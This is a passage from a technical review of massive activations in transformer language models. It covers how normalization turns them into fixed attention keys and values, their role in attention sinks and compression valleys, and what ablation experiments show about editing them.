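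The balance does not explain the decline that follows. In the 51-million-parameter model, $\lVert w \rVert$ kept rising, from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so their product, the activation, fell from about 45 to 37. Both values are well below the threshold of 100, which McClendon and colleagues deliberately do not apply to small models.

Results from models of ordinary size are consistent with this. Sun and colleagues trained a 7B model on 100 billion tokens with a standard weight decay coefficient of 0.1 and measured a largest activation of 3,818. Without weight decay, the largest activation reached 12,275 and the model predicted text slightly worse. A run on 200 billion tokens ended with a largest activation of 1,848 and better predictions. The lower value would fit a rise followed by a decline, but two end points do not show what happened between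 them.

The source of the outward force is less clear. McClendon and colleagues found that the raw gradient on the relevant weights is far too weak to counteract the decay. The optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its past gradients, so a small but steady gradient can produce a sizeable step. After this adjustment, the force on the large channels exceeds the decay, while the force on randomly chosen channels stays near zero.

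A 2026 theory by Yihong Chen, Zhouchen Lin and Quanming Yao offers a reason why training would favour large values. A token that many later tokens attend to receives training gradients from all of them. The backward pass through RMSNorm divides a gradient by the root-mean-square size of the token's vector, so a very large vector protects the token from excessive updates. To test this, McClendon and colleagues ablated one large channel at a time. The product of gradient and vector size stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as the theory predicts. The test is weak, because removing even the largest channel changed the vector's size by only about 5%, and over such a small range an inverse relation is hard to distinguish from no relation.

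In a stronger experiment, McClendon and colleagues disturbed the activations and then resumed training for a few hundred steps. When they doubled the weights that write the largest channel, training reduced the activation again, and when they set those weights to zero, training rebuilt it. They then enlarged the token's vector by the same overall amount in two ways, either through the largest channel alone or through the top 16 together. Training removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second, so it seems to regulate the vector's total size rather than any particular channel.

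These experiments used only the 51-million-parameter model. Layers at several depths write to each channel in that model, so McClendon and colleagues had to change the weights at every layer to alter one. They also found that its large channels form a continuum, whereas fully trained Pythia models have a few that stand far apart from the rest. In a 7B model, one or two step-up blocks write the massive activations abruptly. This pattern may depend on scale or long training, and whatever limits massive activations in the small model may not limit them in the large one.

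## How normalization and attention use them

Every block between the step-up and step-down blocks applies RMSNorm to its input, which discards a vector's length and keeps its proportions. In LLaMA2-7B, where a spike token's activation can reach 2,622, the middle attention blocks therefore receive a vector with two moderately large entries and the rest close to zero. This vector is nearly identical for every spike token in every text. Many attention heads put most of their attention weight on these tokens, and researchers disagree about what that achieves.

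### A spike token after RMSNorm

The two largest values in LLaMA2-7B, 2,622 and 1,547, very probably belong to the same token. The other 4,094 channels of that token add so little that the length of its vector is close to

$$\sqrt{2622^2 + 1547^2} \approx 3044$$

RMSNorm rescales the vector to a length of 64 by multiplying every channel by 64/3,044, or about 0.021. The massive activations become 55 and 33, and a value of 0.2, the median magnitude at this layer, becomes 0.004. An ordinary token's normalized vector also has a length of 64, but its length comes from thousands of channels with magnitudes around 1.

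The smaller pair of massive activations in the same model probably belongs to the first full stop or line break. After normalization, its values are almost the same as those of the larger pair, as the table shows. The lengths and normalized values in the table are calculated from the magnitudes that Sun and colleagues (2024) measured.

| | Raw magnitudes | Length | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
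| Larger pair | 2,622 and 1,547 | 3,044 | 55.1 and 32.5 |
| Smaller pair | 802 and 477 | 933 | 55.0 and 32.7 |

The raw vectors differ in length by a factor of more than three, but the normalized entries differ by less than 1%. The remaining channels are small but nonzero. The fifth-largest value in this hidden state, 157, would normalize to 3.3 if it belonged to the first token and to 10.8 if it belonged to the delimiter.

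Normalization also sets a ceiling. No channel can exceed the length of the whole vector, so

$$|\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_i| = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{|h_i|}{\lVert h \rVert} \le \sqrt{d}$$

which is 64 in LLaMA2-7B, however large the massive activation. Once a few channels dominate the vector, making them larger hardly changes what the next block receives. The 7B models that Sun and colleagues (2026) trained fit this. Without weight decay, the largest activation was about three times the baseline value, yet the share of heads with an attention sink was 33.8%, against 46.0% in the baseline.

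Normalization also removes much of the variation between texts. If the largest values rise and fall together, as their fixed ratio implies, RMSNorm cancels their variation entirely. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors of different spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B pointed in various directions before the step-up block but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. LayerNorm has a similar effect. In Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm, Sun and colleagues (2024) found that the normalized vectors of a first token and a line break were extremely similar. The learned gains preserve this similarity because they are the same for every token.

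### Keys and the gap in attention scores

The key of a spike token depends almost entirely on the columns of the key matrix $W_K$ that belong to the spike channels. In LLaMA2-7B, where the larger value is positive and the smaller negative, the key is

$$k_s = W_K\,\tilde h_s \approx 55\,w_1 - 33\,w_2$$

with $\tilde h_s$ the normalized copy and $w_1$ and $w_2$ the two columns. The formula leaves out the position-dependent rotation that Llama models apply to queries and keys. A key in this model has 128 coordinates, but the spike tokens' keys all lie in the plane of two fixed vectors, and the fixed ratio keeps them close to a single point in it. Sun and colleagues (2026) report that such keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions. They describe massive activations as implicit parameters, because the resulting key depends on the weights and hardly at all on the text. It is as if training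 had given each head one extra constant vector.

Whether a head has a sink then depends on its queries. In a sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the spike tokens' key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the spike token's attention score is higher by a steady margin. In other heads, the queries are not consistently closer to the spike tokens' key, and attention depends on the content. Sun and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a two-dimensional t-SNE map of one head of each type. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the map can illustrate this difference but not measure it.

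Their training runs provide a better test. If a sink requires the head to keep two groups of keys apart, heads with more coordinates should form sinks more easily. When the researchers raised the number of coordinates per head from 8 to 128, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4.1% to 46.0%. Larger heads also give the model more attention capacity, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the total number of coordinates fixed. The share still rose, from 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 coordinates to 52.1% with 16 heads of 256.

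Attention scores depend more on the angle between query and key than on the length of the key. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, even though its hidden state is very long. Its key still produces high scores because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries. The entry of 55 above can produce a short key only if the matching column of $W_K$ is small or another column largely cancels it.

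The scores also vary little from one attending token to another. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) appended 128 random tokens, one at a time, to a short text and recorded how strongly each one attended to every earlier token in the open model OLMo-7B. In layer 24, the scores for the first token and the full stop varied far less than those for the other words.

Because softmax exponentiates the scores, a modest gap is enough. Sun and colleagues (2024) averaged the scores over all heads in LLaMA2-7B and found slightly positive values for spike tokens and mostly negative ones for the rest. As an invented example, suppose that a sink's score is 6 higher than the equal scores of 99 other tokens. Then its share of the attention is

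$$\frac{e^{6}}{e^{6} + 99} \approx 0.80$$

With 4,095 other tokens and the same gap, the share falls to 9%. This fits the finding in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that sinks became less frequent as sequences grew longer.

The order of events across layers supports the link between massive activations and sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the two spike tokens from layer 3 onwards, directly after the layer that writes the massive activations. Shi and colleagues also saw sinks consistently in the layers after the massive activations begin. They found one sink in the same layer that writes the massive activations, but these cannot have caused it, because attention runs before the feed-forward block writes them. They attribute this sink to a rigid direction that the token's vector already has by then.

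Massive activations can produce attention sinks, but Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models that form sinks without them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that some models have additional sinks that differ fundamentally from those at the BOS token. The account above may not apply to these additional sinks.

### Values and the constant term

The value vector of a spike token is nearly constant for the same reason as its key. To see what it contributes, Sun and colleagues (2024) split the output of a head at token $t$ into two sums:

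$$o_t = \sum_{j \in C} a_{tj}\, v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \notin C} a_{tj}\, v_j$$

The set $C$ contains the tokens on which attention concentrates. For the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in LLaMA2-7B, these are "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum is nearly identical at all the tokens that follow. The same pattern appeared for four other prompts at layers 3, 15 and 30, with a different constant vector at each layer. Sun and colleagues conclude that these tokens supply an implicit attention bias, a fixed vector added to the output whatever the input. They show the similarity of the sums in plots but don't report a number for it.

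Let $P_t$ be the total weight that token $t$ gives to $C$, and suppose that the tokens in $C$ share a value vector $v_s$. The first sum is then $P_t\,v_s$, which is constant only as long as $P_t$ is, and the remaining tokens share a weight of $1 - P_t$. If $P_t$ is 0.95 at one token and 0.30 at another, the added vector is about a third as long at the second token, and the total weight on the remaining tokens is fourteen times as large. The sink therefore adds a multiple of $v_s$ and reduces the contribution of the other tokens by an adjustable amount. How much the added vector matters depends on its length, which is small in most sink heads. Guo and colleagues accordingly describe its contribution as close to nothing, while Sun and colleagues (2024) treat it as a bias that the model needs.

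Sun and colleagues also suggest why such a bias would end up at these tokens. In every training text, the first token is the only one that all the others can attend to. Full stops and line breaks carry little meaning, so overwriting their vectors loses little information. Overwriting them only after a few layers would give attention time to copy any meaning they have to other positions. These reasons are plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests them.

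The word "sparse" has several meanings in this literature. The normalized vector of a spike token is sparse because nearly all of its length lies in two or three channels out of thousands. A row of attention weights is sparse when a few tokens receive nearly all the weight. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents each hidden state with a few active directions out of a large learned set, and those directions need not line up with channels. One kind of sparsity does not guarantee another. For example, a sink head gives most of its weight to a single token, but the ordinary tokens that attend to it have normalized vectors with thousands of sizeable entries.

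### Proposed purposes of the sink

An attention head's weights must sum to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to add. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues suggested in 2023 that models put this unneeded attention on the first token. Guo and colleagues developed the idea into a theory of active and dormant heads and tested it on an artificial task. Their texts use 64 different characters. Each character is drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the character before it, except after one of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), when the text repeats the character before the trigger. After "at", for example, the next character is "a".

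They trained a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward block on this task. At trigger characters, the head attended to the preceding character, which the model has to copy. Everywhere else, it attended to the BOS token, which had the shortest value vector in the text. When they set the head's output to zero, copying failed completely, but the other predictions stayed as good as before. The head is therefore dormant except at trigger characters, and the feed-forward block is enough for the other predictions.

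Their theory explains how training can drive such a sink to extremes. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the BOS token relative to the others. While the BOS token's value is small, a higher $\Delta$ removes irrelevant content from the head's output, and the remaining error creates a training pressure that shrinks as $\Delta$ grows:

$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} \propto e^{-2\Delta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta(t) \approx \tfrac12 \ln t$$

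Conversely, while $\Delta$ is large, training pushes the BOS token's value towards a vector that raises the scores of all possible next characters equally, which does not affect the prediction. Each change reinforces the other. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with ReLU, which allows weights of zero, neither the sink nor the short value vector developed, as expected from the theory.

The proof treats the two halves separately, holding one quantity fixed while the other changes. It also shows that there are equally good solutions in which $\Delta$ is small and the BOS token's value cancels the unwanted content instead. The theory therefore describes how a sink grows but does not show that training must produce one.

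Full-size models behave similarly in several respects. In layer 16 of LLaMA2-7B (counting from 0), Guo and colleagues found a head that treats the first token as a sink on Wikipedia text but attends to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero clearly worsened predictions on code and barely affected those on Wikipedia. They chose this head because its behaviour is easy to interpret, and they report many others that depend on context in less obvious ways. In OLMo-7B, the attention that layer 24 gives to sink tokens rose early in training to between 90% and 100%, and the value vectors of those tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Guo and colleagues say the evidence for logarithmic growth of the score in OLMo is inconclusive.

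Sun and colleagues (2026) added gates that multiply the output of attention by a learned factor. When the model computed the gate from the current hidden state, separately for each head, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4%. With one gate per channel, it fell to 4.5%. Gates with fixed factors left it between 41% and 44%, and gates computed only from a token's position left it at 41.1%. Most sinks thus become unnecessary when the gate can respond to the text, which strongly supports the idea that sinks let heads reduce their output when the context calls for it.

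Another theory is that sinks prevent over-mixing across the network's layers. Each attention block replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens, which over many layers could make all tokens alike. Yihe Dong and colleagues proved in 2021 that this happens in a simplified transformer without residual connections. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue for the theory in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, and report in support that context length, model depth and the way training packs documents together all influence how sinks behave. In the formula above, a $P_t$ near 1 leaves little weight for other tokens.

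Under this theory, the sink's own content could still spread everywhere if every token attends to the sink. Massive activations might prevent this. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, an ICML 2026 paper, proposes that attention sinks limit mixing among the other tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the rest. A simple way to picture this is that normalization shrinks the entries carrying the sink's own content to about 0.004 before any attention head uses them. The paper also reports that suppressing massive activations weakened the sinks, but removing the sink token's value vector restored them. Sinks therefore seem to need a token that adds nothing harmful, and massive activations are one way to provide it.

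Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that sinks make attention favour nearby context. They observed that, apart from the sink, sink heads attend mainly to tokens close to the query. When no nearby token has a high score, the sink takes most of the weight that would otherwise spread over hundreds of distant tokens. It does not shift weight from distant tokens to near ones, because softmax divides all weights by the same sum and so leaves the ratios among the other tokens' weights unchanged.

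To test the idea, Sun and colleagues changed which positions counted towards the training loss. When every position counted, 42.1% of heads had a sink with a maximum length of 256 tokens, and 46.0% with 4,096. The share fell to 13.0% when only positions 1,024 to 4,096 counted, and to 1.2% when only positions 2,048 to 4,096 did. They conclude that training on short contexts causes most sinks. However, they measured sinks on 64-token sequences, and the last two models were never trained to predict tokens at such early positions. The result shows that sinks become rare at early positions in such models, but they may still occur at later ones. Massive activations also grew tenfold, to 38,470, in the run that started at 1,024, so they do not simply rise and fall with the number of sinks.

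These explanations overlap, because a head that does nothing also mixes nothing and ignores distant text, but they make different predictions about when sinks should form. If sinks mainly prevented over-mixing in long texts, models trained on longer texts should have more of them, yet a sixteenfold increase in maximum length raised the share by only four percentage points. The measurement at 64 tokens weakens this objection too. The gating experiment is easier to interpret, and it favours the dormant-head account without excluding the others. Shi and colleagues found that moderately weakening sinks improved their models' results while removing them completely made the results worse, so trained models seem to have more sinks than is ideal.

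### One direction dominates the sequence

Massive activations also affect any measurement that treats the hidden states of a text as a whole. Take the vectors of all $T$ tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix $X$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ describe how the total squared length of the rows divides among perpendicular directions, with $p_j = \sigma_j^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$ the share of direction $j$. The entropy

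$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

is high when many directions have similar shares and close to zero when one direction has almost everything. Oscar Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that this entropy drops sharply in the middle layers of language models and later recovers, a pattern called a compression valley.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proved that a single very long row is enough to produce it. Let $x_0$ be the vector of the spike token, $M = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2$ its squared length and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all other rows. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle between $x_0$ and row $x_i$. Then

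$$\sigma_1^2 \;\ge\; M + \gamma R, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \ne 0} \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_i$$

The proof is short. By definition, $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total that the squared projections of all rows onto any one direction can reach. It must therefore be at least as large as the total for the direction of $x_0$ itself. In that direction, $x_0$ contributes $M$ and every other row contributes $\lVert x_i \rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$. Dividing by the overall total $M + R$ gives a lower limit for the leading share and an upper limit for the entropy:

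$$p_1 \ge p = \frac{M + \gamma R}{M + R}, \qquad H(X) \le -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p) + (1-p)\log(r-1)$$

where $r$ is the number of nonzero singular values. The last term covers the case in which the remaining directions share what is left equally.

The strength of the compression depends on the length of the text as well as on the model. In LLaMA2-7B, $M$ is about 9.27 million for the first token. The delimiter has a squared length of about 0.87 million and points in the same direction, so all of it counts towards $\gamma R$. If each ordinary token has a length of 32 (channels of about 0.5) and is perpendicular to the spike tokens, one direction holds at least 99.9% of the total in a text of ten tokens, and the entropy is at most 0.012 bits out of a possible 3.3. In a text of 4,096 tokens, still under these assumptions, the squared lengths of the ordinary tokens add up to about 4.2 million,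 and the guaranteed share drops to 71%.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the effect in six models, including Pythia 410M, LLaMA3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using 7,500 grade-school math problems. In the layers where the length of the BOS token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, the entropy fell below 0.5 bits and nearly all heads developed a sink. Layer-to-layer changes in vector length had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the share of heads with a sink one layer later. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, the measured entropy was almost equal to the theoretical limit. Checks on models of up to 120 billion parameters showed the same pattern, although each used only one prompt.

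To test causation, they removed the output of the first feed-forward block at the BOS token of LLaMA3 8B. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and no head developed a sink. Other studies place this model's step-up block one layer later, so the experiment may have kept the token from reaching the trigger direction without disabling the amplifier. Either way, it prevented both the massive activation and the compression. In some other models, sinks persisted after the compression disappeared.

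Gemma 7B reaches the same state differently. All its tokens start with long vectors, and the model shortens those of ordinary tokens rather than lengthening the first token's. As the formula for $p$ implies, compression depends on the ratio of the first token's vector length to that of ordinary tokens. Compression ends because this ratio falls. In most models, the vectors of ordinary tokens start to grow at about half depth, and the ratio drops from over 1,000 to below 10 in the last layers.

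Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these results to propose a broader theory, in which early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it and stop the mixing, and late layers refine it for prediction. As evidence that compression is useful, they cite results on 32 tasks, such as classification and retrieval, that use hidden states as summaries of a text. Performance was best between 25% and 75% of a model's depth, by a margin of 10 to 20% over early and late layers.

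This agreement in depth does not show that compression causes the better results. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) found the same surge and compression at layer 11 of Evo, a model trained on DNA, and recommends taking representations from layer 10, just before the compression fully sets in. The theorem applies to the matrix that includes the spike token, and one long row can produce near-zero entropy no matter how varied the other rows are. Delisle and Tan found that PC1 loses its dominance in Llama-3.1-8B once the first position is left out, so the ordinary tokens are not confined to one direction.

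## What happens when they are changed in a trained model

Setting the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at a single layer ruins the model's performance, while setting them to their average values barely affects it. Sun and colleagues (2024) tested both edits in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They ran each model up to the layer where its massive activations first appear, overwrote those values in the hidden state, and then ran the remaining layers. That layer was layer 2 in the 7B model, where the edit changed four values, and layer 4 in the 13B model. They computed the averages over 100 sequences from RedPajama, a public text corpus. The table gives perplexity on three other corpora and mean accuracy on five question-answering tests.

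| Model | Edit | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

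Both models scored no better than guessing when their massive activations were set to zero. Guessing would average about 40%, because three of the five tests have two answer choices and the other two usually have four.

The infinite perplexity probably reflects limited numerical precision, which makes it less informative than it looks. Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability can round to zero. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, one such rounding makes it infinite. Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations of the same model with a BOS token in front of the text and measured a perplexity of 8,977 on WikiText. Uniform guessing among the model's 32,000 tokens would give 32,000.

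As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of values of about median size, and performance did not drop, so the model can lose a few arbitrary values at that layer without harm. But this control is a much smaller edit, because zeroing a value of 0.2 barely changes the vector. A fairer control would zero other values in the thousands, but the hidden state has none.

The same contrast appears in vision models. Sun and colleagues edited the two largest values at layer 13 of CLIP's large vision transformer. Zeroing them clearly reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, while setting them to their means had a negligible effect. Sun and colleagues also tested DINOv2 models that have registers, which are extra learned tokens added to the image patches. In the largest of these models, the massive activations occur at only one register. They replaced every register's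 whole vector with its mean at the output of every layer. Accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in the three smaller ones.

### Why the mean works and zero does not

The difference is in the normalized copy that the next block receives. The table below extends the earlier calculation for the first token of LLaMA2-7B to both edits. It assumes that the vector of all channels except the two spike channels has a length of 32, or about 0.5 per channel.

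| Edit | First spike channel | Second spike channel | Ordinary channel of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | −32.5 | 0.011 |
| Mean (2,557 and −1,507) | 55.1 | −32.5 | 0.011 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Setting the massive activations to zero removes the constant that the attention heads use to compute the spike token's key and value. It also makes all the token's other channels about 95 times larger after normalization, so the heads receive an input much like an ordinary token's. Setting the massive activations to their mean instead restores the constant and keeps the other channels small.

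Replacing massive activations with their means works, which shows that later layers do not use the small variations from text to text. This result is only weak evidence that the exact magnitude matters, because halving both massive activations would also leave the normalized copy of the hidden state almost unchanged. Halving them might have more effect in the late blocks that cancel them.

The effect of replacing massive activations with a mean also depends on which mean is used. Raman and colleagues used the mean of all the values in the same array, most of which are small and of either sign. That mean is close to zero, and using it did almost as much damage as zeroing. At the output of the feed-forward block in LLaMA3.1-8B, it raised perplexity on WikiText to 21,281. This result is compatible with the Llama 2 experiments, where replacing each massive activation with its own average was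 harmless.

### The damage is not universal

Owen and colleagues repeated the zero and mean edits in the 17 of their 18 models that have massive activations. They calculated separate means for first tokens and for later ones, since the magnitudes at these positions differ widely. With these means, perplexity stayed essentially the same. The results of zeroing ranged from no measurable harm to complete collapse. These are the WikiText perplexities for 14 of the models, all with a BOS token:

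| Model | Original | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
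| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |

In the other three models, GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, zeroing changed perplexity by at most 0.15 on any of the three corpora. Eight of the 17 models thus got little or no worse on WikiText. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would harm, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse where massive activations rise quickly, stay constant and fall quickly.

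That tendency suggests a limit of the method, which edited each model only once, at the layer where massive activations first appeared. In Phi-2 and OPT, they build up gradually over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they rise in several steps. If only the first part of the build-up is zeroed, later blocks can still add the rest, so some edits may have been harmless because the massive activation came back. This cannot be the whole explanation, because magnitudes also keep growing from layer to layer in Gemma-3-4B, yet zeroing raised its perplexity 25-fold.

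Raman and colleagues found a similar difference between models when they zeroed massive activations at the output of the feed-forward blocks. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 14.8 to only 14.9 in GPT-2, but from 6.5 to about 71,800 in Qwen2.5-7B, and all three of their Llama models collapsed. Their largest figures deserve little weight. For LLaMA2-13B, they report a perplexity of about 1.3 million on WikiText and 7,128 on C4, whereas Sun and colleagues found that the two corpora gave similar values. Their table also lists 1,301,562.25 for two different models, which is probably a copying error.

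### Clamping whole channels

An edit repeated at every layer prevents later blocks from restoring the value. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) clamped three spike channels in each of three models, setting each channel at every layer to either zero or its median at that layer. The test used eight sequences, and the controls clamped three random channels instead. In the table, attention is the average share of tokens' attention that goes to the BOS token, and loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

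| Model | Clamped channels | Attention to BOS | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 138, 378, 447 | 0.547 → 0.550 | 3.8 → 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 130, 357, 966 | 0.640 → 0.713 | 3.4 → 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 0.675 → 0.049 | 3.2 → 14.1 |

Clamping random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18. Clamping the spike channels badly damaged all three models, including GPT-2, whose perplexity rose from about 45 to about 4,000. A single edit to GPT-2 was harmless, and this difference fits the idea that later blocks rebuild what one edit removes. But Li's clamping also changes the spike channels at ordinary tokens. If those channels carry large or informative values there too, as the outlier dimensions in *BERT Busters* do, the damage cannot be attributed to massive activations alone.

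The sink collapsed only in Llama-3-8B, where the heads seem to attend to nearly everything equally after the edit. The entropy of the attention weights, a measure of how widely they spread, rose from 1.37 to 3.84, and perfectly even attention would give about 3.9. Li describes the effect as surgical because the attention that tokens give to themselves (0.047 to 0.044) and to the preceding token (0.046 to 0.040) hardly changed. But if every token in a 128-token sequence spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, both averages would also be roughly 0.04, as would the attention to BOS. The model has therefore probably lost much of its content-based attention along with the sink. Its loss of 14.1 is worse than that of uniform guessing, which would be about 11.8 with Llama 3's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens.

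Li also measured how strongly repeated attention could amplify differences between tokens. Because the first token can attend only to itself, applying any attention matrix $A$ again and again eventually copies the first token's content to all positions. Subtracting this end state leaves a remainder, whose possible temporary growth has a lower limit called the Kreiss constant:

$$R = A - \mathbf{1}e_0^\top, \qquad K = \sup_{|z|>1}(|z|-1)\,\lVert (zI-R)^{-1}\rVert \;\le\; \sup_k \lVert R^k\rVert$$

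Here $\mathbf{1}e_0^\top$ is the matrix in which every token gives all its attention to the first token. In Llama-3-8B, clamping raised $K$ from 1.41 to 7.44, close to the value for randomly shuffled attention weights. Li concludes that sinks damp such growth. The calculation covers only attention weights, not value matrices or feed-forward blocks.

Li attributes the difference between the models to architecture, since Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and applies rotary position encoding to whole queries and keys, while the other two use LayerNorm and handle position differently. But Llama-3-8B is the only model on its side of the comparison, so size, training data or some other difference could equally be responsible. A leftover large channel is unlikely to explain why the sink survives in Pythia-410m, because McClendon and colleagues found that the same three channels make up 99% of the spike token's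 squared length. The sink in that model must depend on something else, perhaps on what remains of the first token's vector after normalization enlarges it.

The order in which spikes and sinks appear suggests that spikes cause sinks, whereas some of the edits suggest they do not. Li compared the layer where the first token's largest value jumps most with the layer where attention to that token jumps most. The spike came two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia-410m, and at the same layer in Llama-3-8B. The spike never came after the sink, which is evidence against spikes being a by-product of attention dynamics. But the sink survived clamping only in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, the two models where the spike clearly came first, so appearing earlier is not enough to show that massive activations cause sinks.

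### What the late blocks do when there is nothing to cancel

The effect of zeroing an early massive activation also depends on the step-down blocks, which normally cancel it. If these blocks still add their usual value, the first token ends up with a massive activation of the opposite sign. If their output depends on the value they cancel, they should add little. The step-down block in LLaMA2-7B seems more likely to add little, because it is a quadratic amplifier like the step-up block, and zeroing changes the direction of its input.

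The closest experimental evidence suggests the opposite. Raman and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B without its residual connections, and layer 39 still produced a large value at the same channel and token as the early massive activation, with the opposite sign. Removing the connections disturbs the input of every block, so this is not a clean test of the edit. A direct test would zero the early value, leave the rest of the network intact and record what the step-down blocks write.

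Even if the late blocks do write an uncancelled value, it probably causes little of the damage. Block 62 of 64 does the cancelling in LLaMA2-7B, so only one later attention block could spread a leftover value to other tokens. Otherwise, the first token's final state affects only the prediction of the second token. Raman and colleagues also counted the late writes among the massive activations that blocks generate themselves, and describe replacing all of these. If their edit removed the late writes too, an uncancelled value cannot explain why LLaMA3.1-8B collapsed.

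### Resistance to small changes in the input

Another measure of the damage, besides perplexity, is how easily small, deliberately chosen changes to the input flip a model's predictions. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, changing the pixels for an image model and the token embeddings for language models. Consistency in the table is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were originally correct.

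| Model | Values zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT on Shakespeare | none | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT on Shakespeare | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT on Shakespeare | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% |
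| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% |

Their explanation concerns the points where a network's response changes abruptly. A unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ that passes only positive inputs switches on or off where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. The distance of an input $x$ from that boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

If one channel of $x$ is very large and $w$ gives it enough weight, the input lies too far from the boundary for a small change to push it across. Consistent with this, zeroing the largest values in the Shakespeare model raised the average number of boundaries near an input from 11.7 to 43.1, while zeroing random values barely changed it (11.6).

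The proof assumes a network without attention or normalization. In a pre-norm model, normalization caps the value of each channel, which also limits how far a massive activation can move the input from a boundary. RMSNorm could also protect a spike token by shrinking changes in its ordinary channels. In the LLaMA2-7B example above, it would reduce a change of 0.1 to about 0.002.

Fahradyan and colleagues measured consistency because the edits also lowered accuracy, but this does not fully separate the loss of robustness from the loss of accuracy. A damaged model may make its predictions with less confidence, which would make them easier to flip for any reason. Their other evidence is that large activations and robustness rise together during the training of several models, which does not show that one causes the other. They also found large values at every token in GPT and Pythia, so the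 results of the edits in those models may reflect outlier features more than the rare values seen in LLaMA2.

### Masking part of the spike token's input

Shi and colleagues report that a milder edit can improve a model. Their method, WeMask, starts at the layer where massive activations emerge and changes only what the attention blocks receive from the spike token. In each layer, it ranks the channels by the learned gains $w$ of the RMSNorm before attention and sets those with the largest gains to zero:

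$$\tilde h_0 = h_0 \odot (1 - m), \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ if } |w_i| \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest, else } 0$$

The mask rate is the fraction of channels the method removes. The massive activation stays in the residual stream. The method is meant to make the spike token's direction less fixed, so that attention can depend more on the text.

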